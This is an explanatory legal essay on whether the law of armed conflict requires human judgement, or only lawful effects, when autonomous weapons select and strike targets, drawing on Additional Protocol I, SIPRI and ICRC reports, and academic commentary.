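# Does the law of armed conflict require human judgement, or only lawful effects?

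## The rules on attacks, and weapons that select their own targets

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, consists of the treaties and customary rules that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. A different branch of law governs whether a state may go to war, and IHL binds aggressor and defender alike. It covers civil wars as well as wars between states. It imposes duties on states, non-state armed groups and the individuals who fight for them, and courts can try those individuals for war crimes.

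The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that states adopted in 1977 to supplement the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. For militaries outside the Protocol, customary rules matter more. These rules bind every party to a conflict because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. Most of the Protocol's rules on attacks are also customary, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to the website PolicyRisk, the United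 States accepts much of the Protocol as custom and refused to ratify it because of a provision on the combatant status of guerrillas. That objection leaves the rules on attacks largely unaffected. But custom preserves the substance of a rule more reliably than its exact wording, and some arguments about autonomous weapons depend on a particular phrase.

### Four rules on attacks

Article 49 of the Protocol defines an attack broadly, so that any violence against the adversary counts, even when the side using it is on the defensive. An air-defence battery that shoots down incoming bombers is therefore carrying out attacks.

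Under the rule of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52), attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 also protects anyone who is hors de combat, that is, out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote IHL, gives the example of a civilian lorry that an army requisitions to drive soldiers to the front. The lorry is a lawful target while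 it does that job and a civilian object again once the job ends. (The paper shares its main title with the SIPRI report.) Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, so their status seldom changes. Where there is doubt about a person, or about an object that normally serves civilians, the Protocol presumes civilian status.

An attacker who wishes civilians no harm can still break the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4). The ban covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. A crew that fires rockets into a town because enemy troops are somewhere inside it violates the rule, whatever the rockets hit. An air force also violates it by treating several separate military objectives in a city as one target and bombing the whole district.

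IHL accepts that lawful attacks sometimes kill civilians, but proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Levelling an occupied block of flats to kill one sniper on the roof would plainly violate this rule. The case would be much harder if the same number of people lived beside the enemy's main headquarters, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect when launching the attack, so the death toll alone cannot establish whether the attack was proportionate. In the ICRC's view, the attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike on the power station that supplies it.

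The last of the four rules, Article 57, requires precautions in attack. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets and minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. If destroying a bridge at three in the morning, when it is empty, serves the commander as well as destroying it at noon, the commander should strike at three. Some of these duties fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and much of the argument over weapons that select their own targets starts from those words.

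### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Lawyers separate the rules on weapons themselves (weapons law) from the rules on how people use them (targeting law). A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it commits a crime. Poison gas is unlawful even if it reaches only enemy combatants.

Boulanin and colleagues list four grounds on which weapons law prohibits a weapon. A treaty may ban it by name, as with biological weapons and blinding lasers. It may be of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It may be indiscriminate by nature, because users cannot aim it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects. Or it may be intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. If a weapon is not prohibited on any of these grounds, the rules on attacks still apply every time someone fires it.

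The most important ground for autonomous weapons is indiscriminateness, and the ICRC takes a strict view of it. It argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its opacity prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, since using it would amount to firing blind. It suspects the same of weapons whose machine-learning software changes their behaviour after activation. The argument is strong on prediction, because a commander who cannot tell what a weapon will hit cannot aim it. It is weaker on explanation, because the treaty's test concerns where the force goes, and extensive trials might show that an opaque system strikes only tanks even if no engineer can say how it recognises them. Boulanin and colleagues ask only that people can reliably foresee the weapon's effects.

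Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method, but according to the SIPRI report, good practice is to start early, involve several disciplines, and rely on empirical evidence and, if possible, independent tests. Lawyers disagree on whether customary law extends the duty to states outside the Protocol, though one such state, the United States, set up its own reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. As of 2021, few states were known to carry out reviews regularly. A software update can change what a weapon strikes, and the ICRC holds that any change affecting how a weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review. Even a good review determines only whether the weapon has lawful uses,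 so a commander who uses it must still apply the rules on attacks each time.

Landmines show how the two bodies of law interact. A mine explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off, with no decision by the soldier who laid it, so the ICRC classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States first tried mainly to regulate their use. A 1907 convention restricted automatic contact mines at sea. Protocols of 1980 and 1996 covered mines on land, and the later one imposed duties such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limited how long mines stay live. Most states then concluded that such rules could not make anti-personnel mines safe enough, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty that bans them. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful within limits.

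### How an autonomous weapon works

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Boulanin and colleagues used a definition like this in 2021, and the ICRC's is close to theirs. There was no internationally agreed definition at the time, and states agreed on wording in Geneva only in 2026.

A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area, could be built to destroy one type of tank. A soldier activates it and sends it over a valley. Its sensors measure heat and shapes on the ground, and software compares the measurements with a target profile, the stored description of what the weapon will strike. Here, the profile contains the tank's outline and heat signature. When the match is close enough, the munition dives and explodes without a further order from anyone. Other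 weapons that select their own targets detect radar signals, sound, weight, speed or movement, and many of them need no artificial intelligence.

Militaries have practical reasons to want autonomous weapons, which can react faster than a human operator and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link.

The definition leaves out a good deal of military automation. It does not cover a missile that steers itself to a target a soldier has picked, or a drone that only navigates by itself. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets, or estimate harm, for a person who then decides.

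How reliably the weapon hits only lawful targets depends on how closely its target profile matches the legal category it stands in for. Sensors detect physical properties, but "military objective" is a legal status that depends partly on context. Some targets can be identified almost entirely by their physical properties. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off. It contrasts this with a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which could easily strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks. A better camera would not solve this problem, because the trucks may be identical except for who is driving them and why.

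A weapon of this kind also changes what its user knows. A gunner who fires at a tank has a particular tank in mind. The soldier who activates the loitering munition knows the type of target, the area and how long the weapon can fly, but not exactly what it will strike, or when, or where in the valley. The tank may have moved next to a school by then, or there may be no tank, only a tractor that looks like one. Boulanin and colleagues observe that the decision to use force comes earlier than with traditional weapons and rests on assumptions about circumstances at the time of the strike.

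How the rules on attacks apply across that gap is disputed, starting with when the attack begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack and that it begins when the weapon is activated, the last point at which a person can make the legal assessment. The user must then be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, wherever and whenever it happened within the weapon's area and running time. Nobody can do that for a weapon that roams a city for a week, but it is far more manageable for one that covers an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, which is why the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration. The ICRC assumes, however, that a person must make the assessment, which not everyone accepts.

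### Weapons in use now

Autonomous weapons are already in service. The ICRC's examples include mines; close-in weapon systems, which are rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or base; active protection systems, which intercept projectiles aimed at a vehicle; sensor-fused munitions, which detect a vehicle and fire at it; and certain loitering munitions. Users have mostly kept these weapons, apart from mines, within narrow limits. They typically target missiles, radars or warships, usually where no civilians are present. Many stay in one place, and almost all have an operator who supervises them and can intervene. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armies add artificial intelligence to targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

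That loosening is easiest to see in the war in Ukraine. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both sides have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves to them. She classes the drones deployed in recent years as semi-autonomous and thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones could plausibly be operating within a few years.

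Russia may already have used a weapon that selects its own targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Operators had sent it towards the station, but on the last stretch of the flight it selected its target by AI, with a system reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and blew up short of the tanks. The New York Times published this account, based on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises it. According to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. "Fully autonomous"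 overstates the case, since people chose the station. But if the account is right, the drone fits the definition for the final part of its flight, when it picked the object to hit.

The target profile in this case was a picture of a civilian product. A propane tank can be a military objective if it supplies an army, but it is a civilian object if it supplies motorists and kitchens, and the two look the same on camera. If anyone judged which kind the Zaporizhzhia tanks were, it was the people who chose the station before the drone took over.

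Does IHL require a person to make such a judgement, or only that the expected and actual effects of an attack be lawful, whatever combination of people and machines produces them?

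## The SIPRI report of 2021 and its two readings

SIPRI began a one-year project on this question in early 2020, after several governments had asked for closer study of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded it. Boulanin and colleagues combined desk research with a series of online discussions in June 2020, and they thank 33 experts for taking part. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The report therefore relies on public papers and statements for the views of named states. Most of these went to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

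The SIPRI report describes itself as a "mapping exercise". It lays out the rival views without choosing between them, and it leaves open whether states need a new treaty. It draws one conclusion of its own, that IHL gives no general answer on how people and machines must share the work. Its main evidence is that states and experts disagree, which is fairly weak because a government that wants a weapon, or wants to ban one, has a motive to interpret the law to suit that aim. The report is more useful as a guide to who holds which view, and why.

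### Two readings, three positions

On the effects-based reading, militaries may use any combination of people and machines as long as the "anticipated or actual effects are not unlawful". On the human-judgement reading, IHL "also mandates evaluations and judgements by human beings". This second reading includes every limit on effects and adds a requirement, so the two can conflict only over attacks whose effects would be lawful. Bruun wrote in *Autonomous weapon systems*, a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog later in 2021, that IHL is clear about which effects are unlawful but less clear about how a military may produce lawful ones.

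The SIPRI report also raises the question of whether every attempt to kill a combatant must involve evaluations that people make from their personal knowledge and that reflect their intent. Much ordinary artillery fire would be hard to reconcile with this very demanding version of the human requirement, since the crew fires at coordinates and relies on an observer's report. A workable requirement has to allow some reliance on others.

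Boulanin and colleagues find three positions on who may carry out the rules on attacks. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is explicit that only "natural persons" can be guilty of war crimes. IHL treaties are less explicit about who must do the verifying and weighing that the rules on attacks require.

Some states hold that only people can carry out the rules, and that people must therefore make the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions call for. The SIPRI report cites a Swiss paper of 2017, which describes IHL as "undoubtedly conceived with States and individual humans as agents", and a paper that Venezuela submitted in 2020 on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states. The Swiss remark is hard to dispute as history, but a law can assume that people will do a task without forbidding them to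 do it by other means. The argument therefore still needs support from the wording or purpose of particular rules.

Others think that avoiding unlawful effects matters more than who or what acts. For this view, the SIPRI report cites Israel, Russia, the United States and the researcher Larry Lewis, who asked in a 2020 article whether AI weapons could reduce civilian harm. If they are right, whether a machine can carry out some of the obligations is mainly a technical matter. Russia argues in its paper that autonomous weapons remove risks that come from the operator, including mistakes caused by fatigue, stress or "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". But moral attitudes are also a reason why soldiers hold their fire, so it is strange to list them among the dangers.

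On the middle reading, only people can carry out legal duties, but they may rely on machines to do so, and perhaps should where this reduces unlawful harm. The report's examples of this view are Germany, Australia, the United Kingdom and Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. In line with this reading, a guiding principle that the GGE adopted in 2019 requires states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The report notes that this principle covers responsibility but does not specify how much of the work the responsible person may hand over.

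These positions are less clear-cut than they appear. Later in the same chapter, the report discusses whether machines may make the evaluations that IHL demands, such as whether a soldier is hors de combat, and the papers it cites divide differently on that question.

| State or expert | Who may carry out the rules? | May machines make the evaluations? |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland; Venezuela for the Non-Aligned Movement | Only people | No, people must judge |
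| Germany | Only people, but they may rely on machines | No, people must judge (in a joint paper with eight other states) |
| Australia; United Kingdom; Robert Work | Only people, but they may rely on machines | Yes, as far as the technology allows |
| Russia; United States | Effects matter more than the agent | Yes, as far as the technology allows |

Germany and the United Kingdom both take the middle reading, but they disagree on whether a machine may make the judgement. The middle reading therefore covers both a person judging with a machine's help and a person answering for a judgement the machine has made.

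### Why the report brings in ethics

Boulanin and colleagues link the only-people position to deontological, or duty-based, ethics, which does not judge an act by its results alone. Supporters of the position hold that no one may delegate human deliberation, whatever the results. The authors link the effects position to utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by its consequences. If two attacks would do the same good and the same harm, a utilitarian has no reason to care whether an officer or an algorithm chose the target. The authors suspect that such moral assumptions shape the legal readings, and they recommend that states make these assumptions explicit.

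The suspicion is reasonable, but the labels can mislead. IHL forbids bombing civilians to frighten their government into surrender, even if this would end the war sooner and save lives overall. A strict utilitarian would find that rule hard to accept, but a lawyer who takes the effects-based reading can accept it easily, because that reading requires effects to be lawful, not the best available. A utilitarian could also favour requiring human judgement, on the ground that people catch errors that machines miss. And someone might adopt the human-judgement reading only because of how a treaty article is worded. Settling the debate between the two moral theories would therefore not settle the legal question.

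### Common ground, and where it ends

Both camps expect the user of an autonomous weapon to foresee whether its use could have unlawful effects, so a commander could not release one over a town with no idea of what it might hit. They disagree about what role people must play in foreseeing those effects and in keeping the weapon within limits.

For the effects camp, the task is to translate legal evaluations into terms a machine can apply. Engineers would program target profiles and a method for deciding when the weapon may fire, including threat thresholds. They could also add warnings, fail-safes and self-destruct mechanisms. The translation becomes harder as targets get harder to recognise and the surroundings change more. A person has to supervise the system and step in where the translation fails, but nobody needs to supervise it after activation if tests show that it evaluates accurately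 and as its user intended.

The human-judgement camp replies that these evaluations depend on values and context, so people will have to make them however good the technology becomes. In the valley example, both camps might insist today that an operator watch the loitering munition's video feed, because the software sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank. If a later version almost never made that mistake, the effects camp could stop requiring the operator. The human-judgement camp would still want the strike to rest on a person's judgement, though that person would not necessarily have to watch a screen.

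Some of the human-judgement camp's arguments, however, are about technology. Its members point out that it is hard to find measurable signs that separate a fighter from a civilian, or to program the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Better sensors and software could weaken these arguments. A permanent requirement for human judgement needs a reason that would still hold if a machine performed these tasks well.

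The choice of reading already affects the legal reviews that Article 36 requires before a weapon enters service. If machines may carry out the rules, reviewers should test whether the system itself can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. If only people may, reviewers should ask whether the system helps or hinders its users' compliance. A very accurate system that gives its operator no usable information about what it is about to strike might do well on the first test and badly on the second.

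### Who, what, when and where

Asking in general how much human involvement IHL requires is unproductive, so Boulanin and colleagues ask who must do what, when and where. They call these four dimensions personal, material, temporal and geographical.

The question of "who" includes whether one commander must answer for the decision to use the weapon or a chain of people may share that responsibility. Supporters of a single commander say that this person is best placed to judge the circumstances. Their opponents reply that armed forces already divide targeting decisions among many people, and that this works if it is clear who decides what. Critics of shared responsibility worry that it leaves no one fully responsible.

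Under "what", the SIPRI report considers which evaluations a machine may make and on what information. Some states treat anyone inside a defined zone of heavy fighting as a presumptive target, or accept height, age or gait as signs that a person is a combatant. The report finds no explicit ban on such indicators, but says that relying on them alone is arguably not enough to meet the rules on attacks.

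"When" covers both the start of an attack, which the definition in Article 49 leaves open, and how long an assessment stays valid. The report describes two ways of determining when an attack starts. Under the first, it starts when a person or object comes into direct danger, which for a landmine could be when a soldier lays it or only when a lorry approaches. Under the second, it starts with the act that sets it in motion. The 1996 protocol on mines seems to take this second approach, since it treats placing a mine as using it. "Where" covers how far the weapon may travel and what its user must know about the area.

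The dimensions matter most in combination. An hour's delay between activation and strike matters far more beside a market than over an empty stretch of sea. According to the report, the dominant view among states is that the assessment must come closer in time to the use of force as the surroundings become less predictable and civilians are more likely to be present. Both camps can accept this. One holds that delay and distance make unlawful effects more likely. The other adds that they weaken the connection between a person's judgement and the strike it is supposed to cover.

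### Two questions in one

The choice between the two readings conflates two questions that can be answered separately. One is whether IHL regulates the process that leads to an attack as well as the outcome. The other is whether a human must carry out that process. The report's labels, "utilitarian/effects-based" and "deontological/process-based", blur this distinction because they suggest that anyone who cares about process must also want a human to carry it out.

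The law of armed conflict regulates the process of an attack as well as its effects. Suppose a pilot has time and a drone overhead but bombs a warehouse without checking what is in it, and it turns out to hold only ammunition. The effects are lawful, but she has still broken the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify the target. It does not follow that she had to study the drone's pictures herself. If reliable software had identified the ammunition from those pictures, someone could argue that the attacker had met the duty. Other branches of law also differ on whether a person must carry out a required step. A road-safety law may require a garage to test a car's brakes and accept a machine's reading, while a law on wills may require witnesses to attend in person.

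So a lawyer can consistently require a military to take every step that IHL prescribes while accepting any competent means of taking it. This is the most defensible form of the effects-based reading, although "effects-based" describes it poorly. Supporters of the human-judgement reading therefore have to show that a particular duty requires a person, not just list IHL's procedural duties.

"Effects" is also ambiguous, because the phrase "anticipated or actual effects" joins two standards that can give opposite results. The crew that fires rockets into a town breaks the law whatever they hit, but a careful attack based on good information can be lawful even if it kills people whom nobody could have expected to be there. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a SIPRI follow-up to the 2021 report, found broad agreement that an unintended incident is not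 a violation if it came from a malfunction or mistake that no one intended or foresaw, and if the attacker had taken sufficient care.

The effects-based reading is therefore much closer to the law if it refers to expected effects, but then someone has to form the expectation. Software can calculate that a strike will probably kill two civilians, but asking whether that figure can replace the expectation of the commander who orders the strike raises the same question about human judgement.

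### The Stockholm workshop of 2022

The follow-up drew on papers submitted to the GGE and on a workshop that SIPRI held in Stockholm on 10 and 11 November 2022 with funding from the British foreign ministry. The 27 legal experts who attended came from governments, international organisations and universities. Bruun and colleagues acknowledge that space was limited, that some smaller governments could not send a legal adviser, and that everyone had to work in English. The participants were therefore varied but not a representative sample of the world's states.

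Everyone at the workshop accepted that autonomous weapons may add to human decisions on the use of force but not replace them. The authors also found wide agreement that nothing in treaty or customary law stops people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of the judgements that IHL requires. Just as widely, states agreed that such reliance has limits. Participants gave four reasons:

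- Some rules expressly address people, above all Article 57, with its duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
- No one can transfer accountability to a machine.
- Some rules demand judgements that depend on context and that arguably cannot be translated into technical indicators, such as whether civilian harm would be "excessive".
- Unlimited reliance would contravene the Martens Clause, the treaty provision that people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies.

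These reasons do not all support the same kind of limit. All sides agree that someone must be accountable, and this is compatible with a machine doing most of the work. The claim about technical indicators depends partly on what software can do, so it may weaken as software improves. The wording of Article 57 and the Martens Clause could support a permanent legal bar, but lawyers dispute the meaning of both.

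Workshop participants discussed the presumption of civilian status as a concrete case. Most of them, and perhaps all, agreed that engineers might be able to encode doubt in a weapon, presumably by making it hold fire when its confidence is too low. They wanted such code only as an additional safeguard, with a person still making the decision.

Some states, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, see fewer limits. They find nothing in the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions that prevents heavy reliance on autonomous functions, provided that decisions reflect human agency and people stay accountable. They argue that, if the technology and the circumstances allow, people can exercise their judgement long before the weapon engages a target. Several participants objected that anyone who programs such a judgement in advance must be willing to put numbers on the values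 at stake.

The workshop discussion eventually returned to the division that the 2021 report had described. Bruun and colleagues conclude that states still disagree on whether the limits are legal or merely technical, and they urge each state to say which it means. Until states do so, the agreement that reliance is "not unlimited" commits them to little, because a government can endorse it whether it expects the limits to disappear with the next generation of sensors or thinks they are permanent.

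### Whether the authors have changed their minds

The 2021 report left open whether IHL requires human agency. In the 2023 follow-up, Bruun and colleagues state in a note that they assume human agency is necessary for performing certain obligations, and they give deliberate reasoning and acts of will as examples. This is a step towards the human-judgement reading, although they do not argue for the assumption.

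In *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bruun (2024) went on to recommend human agency as the basis for new rules. The paper was based on another Stockholm exercise, in January 2024, in which experts discussed variations on two imaginary loitering munitions, one for use against armoured vehicles and the other against people. Both were designed to work without a radio link. Many participants would have allowed this only in narrow cases, such as an attack on a large, fixed military installation with no civilians nearby, while others thought constant supervision desirable but not legally required. Participants split about evenly on whether to prohibit a version with machine-learning software on the ground that investigators could not trace how it had reached a decision. Most became uneasy when a scenario combined sources of unpredictability, such as a target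 whose status could change and an area where civilians might be present.

Bruun reports that participants were still divided. Some took a "utilitarian, results-oriented" view of IHL, while others held that its rules require human judgement however sophisticated the technology becomes. She adds that the outcome participants wanted, for political, ethical or operational reasons, probably influenced their legal analysis. Nearly all of them agreed that users must be able to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects, which is how she defines human agency.

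Her definition requires less than the one in the 2023 follow-up, since it no longer mentions deliberation or will. That makes it easier to agree on, because supporters of the effects-based reading also want weapons that users can predict and control. It also leaves out the disputed question of whether a person must make the judgement even when a machine would reach the same result.

The later publications cover a wider subject but do not settle that point. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, which Bruun wrote with Alexander Blanchard in 2025, also covers how far a person may rely on software that only gives advice. In practice, such software can be hard to separate from autonomous weapons. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode in which the operator decides whether to engage and an automatic mode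 in which the system engages without the operator.

Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn governments against expecting manufacturers to deliver weapons that are "lawful by design". They argue that compliance with IHL cannot be engineered, because it depends on how and where people use a system as well as on how it works, and the duty to comply rests primarily with states. A weapon with built-in legal limits may still be involved in violations if soldiers use it in conditions it was not designed for. A supporter of the effects-based reading could agree with all of this, because a weapon's effects are hard to foresee outside its intended conditions.

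## Article 57 and the duties of those who plan or decide

If IHL contains a duty that only a person can perform, it is most likely in Article 57. Bruun and colleagues report that participants in the 2022 Stockholm workshop cited this article more often than any other rule that expressly addresses people. But only one of the article's several paragraphs expressly addresses them.

### Whom the rules address

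Article 57(2)(a) of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) imposes three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. And they must "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm. In ordinary English, "those who" means people, and planning and deciding are things people do.

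The rest of Article 57 mostly uses the passive voice and does not say who must act. Under Article 57(1), "constant care shall be taken" to spare civilians in military operations, which include troop movements as well as attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duties to warn civilians and to choose, from several equally useful targets, the one whose attack would least endanger civilians are also in the passive and do not name who must carry them out.

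The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) compares the civilian harm that "may be expected" with the military advantage "anticipated", but it does not specify whose expectation counts. Lawyers usually apply the standard of a reasonable military commander. This commander is hypothetical, so someone who honestly expected no civilian deaths can still break the rule if a reasonable commander would have expected many.

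Article 51(4), on indiscriminate attacks, concerns where attackers direct their fire and what their weapons can do. It does not mention anyone's judgement, although directing an attack at something normally involves intending to hit it.

| Provision | Key words | Does it name a person? | What does it regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(2)(a) | "those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Yes | Process: verifying, choosing means, deciding |
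| 57(1) and 57(2)(b) | care "shall be taken"; an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" | No | Process: continuing care, and reacting to new information |
| 51(5)(b) | "may be expected"; "anticipated" | No, though someone must form the expectation | Expected outcome |
| 51(4) | "not directed at a specific military objective"; weapons that "cannot be directed" at one | No | How attackers aim, and what the weapon can do |

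None of these provisions makes the lawfulness of an attack depend on what it actually hit. Actual harm matters under Article 85(3), which lists grave breaches, the violations that count as war crimes. An act on that list is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury. Results therefore matter more to criminal liability under the Protocol than to the rules of conduct it sets.

The human-judgement reading relies heavily on the one provision that names people, and the opening of Article 57(2) gives it some further support. The paragraph begins "the following precautions shall be taken" and then lists what those who plan or decide must do. Read strictly, the precaution is verification *by those people*, so an armed force that verified a target perfectly without anyone planning or deciding anything would not have taken the precaution. A lawyer who thinks the law requires only lawful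 effects would answer that "those who plan or decide" merely allocates the work within an army.

### Two attacks with misleading results

Suppose a villager tells an artillery battery that enemy soldiers are sleeping in a school. The battery has a drone and several hours to spare, but its commander orders fire without checking. The shells kill eleven soldiers, the only people in the building.

That same night, another unit prepares to strike an ammunition store in a disused cold-storage plant. Its staff have watched the site for two days, compared drone footage with intercepted radio traffic and chosen a small warhead. They fire after midnight, killing a family of four who had been hiding in the cellar since before the watch began.

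Under the law, the battery may well be at fault and the other unit not, even though only the other unit caused a disaster. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that the duty to verify is not an obligation of result. An attacker must use the most effective means reasonably available to get reliable information, and look for more if there is doubt. Quéguiner, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, considers that a bombing raid on mere suspicion automatically violates the principle of distinction. On that view, the battery broke the law whatever its shells hit. It would have a defence if the villager's account had been detailed and credible and the soldiers had been about to leave, because less checking would then have been feasible.

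Quéguiner applies the same standard to American strikes in Iraq in 2003. According to the reports he cites, US forces attacked buildings because they had fairly good evidence that a senior Iraqi leader was inside. Some of that evidence came from tracing satellite phones, which can change hands. He argues that an attack on a particular person requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. This is hard to reconcile with his point that the law does not demand certainty, but it shows how much an attacker may have to find out before relying on a signal from a device.

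In the cold-storage case, the state would be responsible under international law if negligence caused the family's deaths, but not if they resulted from an honest mistake made despite all feasible precautions. The deaths would be lawful, in the limited sense that no one broke a rule, provided that no other practicable step would have revealed the family's presence.

On 14 April 1999, during the bombing of Yugoslavia, NATO planners began to doubt whether a convoy that their aircraft had already attacked was military. They sent in a slower aircraft to look, held off for more than 20 minutes, and cancelled the operation on learning that the convoy included civilian vehicles. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners may still have been liable, because they should have had these doubts before the first attacks.

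A purely outcome-based reading gives the wrong answer for both the school and the cold-storage plant. A reading based on expected effects does better, since shelling a school on a rumour carries an obvious risk of killing children. But if the villager had been right nineteen times out of twenty, the expected harm might be fairly low, and the commander would still have to send up the drone, because the treaty requires everything feasible, not just enough to bring the risk below some threshold. Defenders of the effects-based reading can accept this by arguing that the law prescribes certain steps because they reduce expected harm, and that software could take those steps.

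Quéguiner quotes a passage that gives some support to those who think the law requires only lawful effects. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that a few failures do not show that precautions are inadequate if those precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases. That reasoning suits software, because testers can measure its error rate. Quéguiner accepts the committee's reasoning provided that investigators also examine each incident and the military changes its precautions when failures recur.

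### The ICRC's case for human assessment

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that human commanders and combatants must fulfil the obligations on the conduct of hostilities, determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and remain accountable for those determinations. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so applying IHL relies on human decisions and actions. It cites the rule addressed to "those who plan or decide" as an example that makes this explicit.

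The paper allows machines to carry out "certain technical tasks", but a person must still decide, for example, whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. The ICRC also objects to calling a weapon's output a "decision", because in its view a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

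The point about abstract entities is correct, but it is not enough to support the ICRC's conclusion. A state is just as abstract when it collects taxes, and computers work out what many people owe without an official looking at each file, though the state still has to answer for the result. By analogy, a machine cannot owe a duty under IHL, but that does not settle which parts of the work the people who do owe it must perform themselves.

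The ICRC's other main reason is that legal status changes with time and circumstances, so someone has to judge it in context. Better technology could weaken this reason, which makes it a less secure basis for a permanent rule.

The paper is more persuasive on particular precautions. According to the paper, those responsible should gather information from all reasonably available sources up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It argues that a built-in safeguard, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, does not fulfil the duty by itself, and that an attacker cannot use the speed of an autonomous weapon as an excuse. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a fuel depot that will still be there tomorrow, and can choose between a weapon that reacts too quickly for anyone to stop it and one that an operator can call off. If the second would reduce the danger to civilians,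 the rules on precautions may require the commander to use it.

This argument rests on the duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to choose means that minimise civilian harm. But the same duty could require the commander to use the autonomous weapon if it were likely to kill fewer civilians.

The ICRC also cites an October 2022 joint statement in which 70 states stressed the need for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". But the wording lets each state decide for itself how much judgement is appropriate.

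### Jensen's case against it

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 does not require human judgement in targeting. In his view, the rules on precautions prescribe an analysis that someone or something must complete, and the law would allow weapons to complete it if they can one day do so at least as well as people. He wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" instead of the "best application humanly possible".

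Jensen goes through Article 57 provision by provision and finds no insurmountable legal obstacle. He says the legal review of a weapon must determine whether the system can apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. He concedes that choosing the least dangerous of several targets "inherently requires judgment", but concludes only that a machine would have to be able to choose correctly. A state may not field a weapon that cannot meet these requirements.

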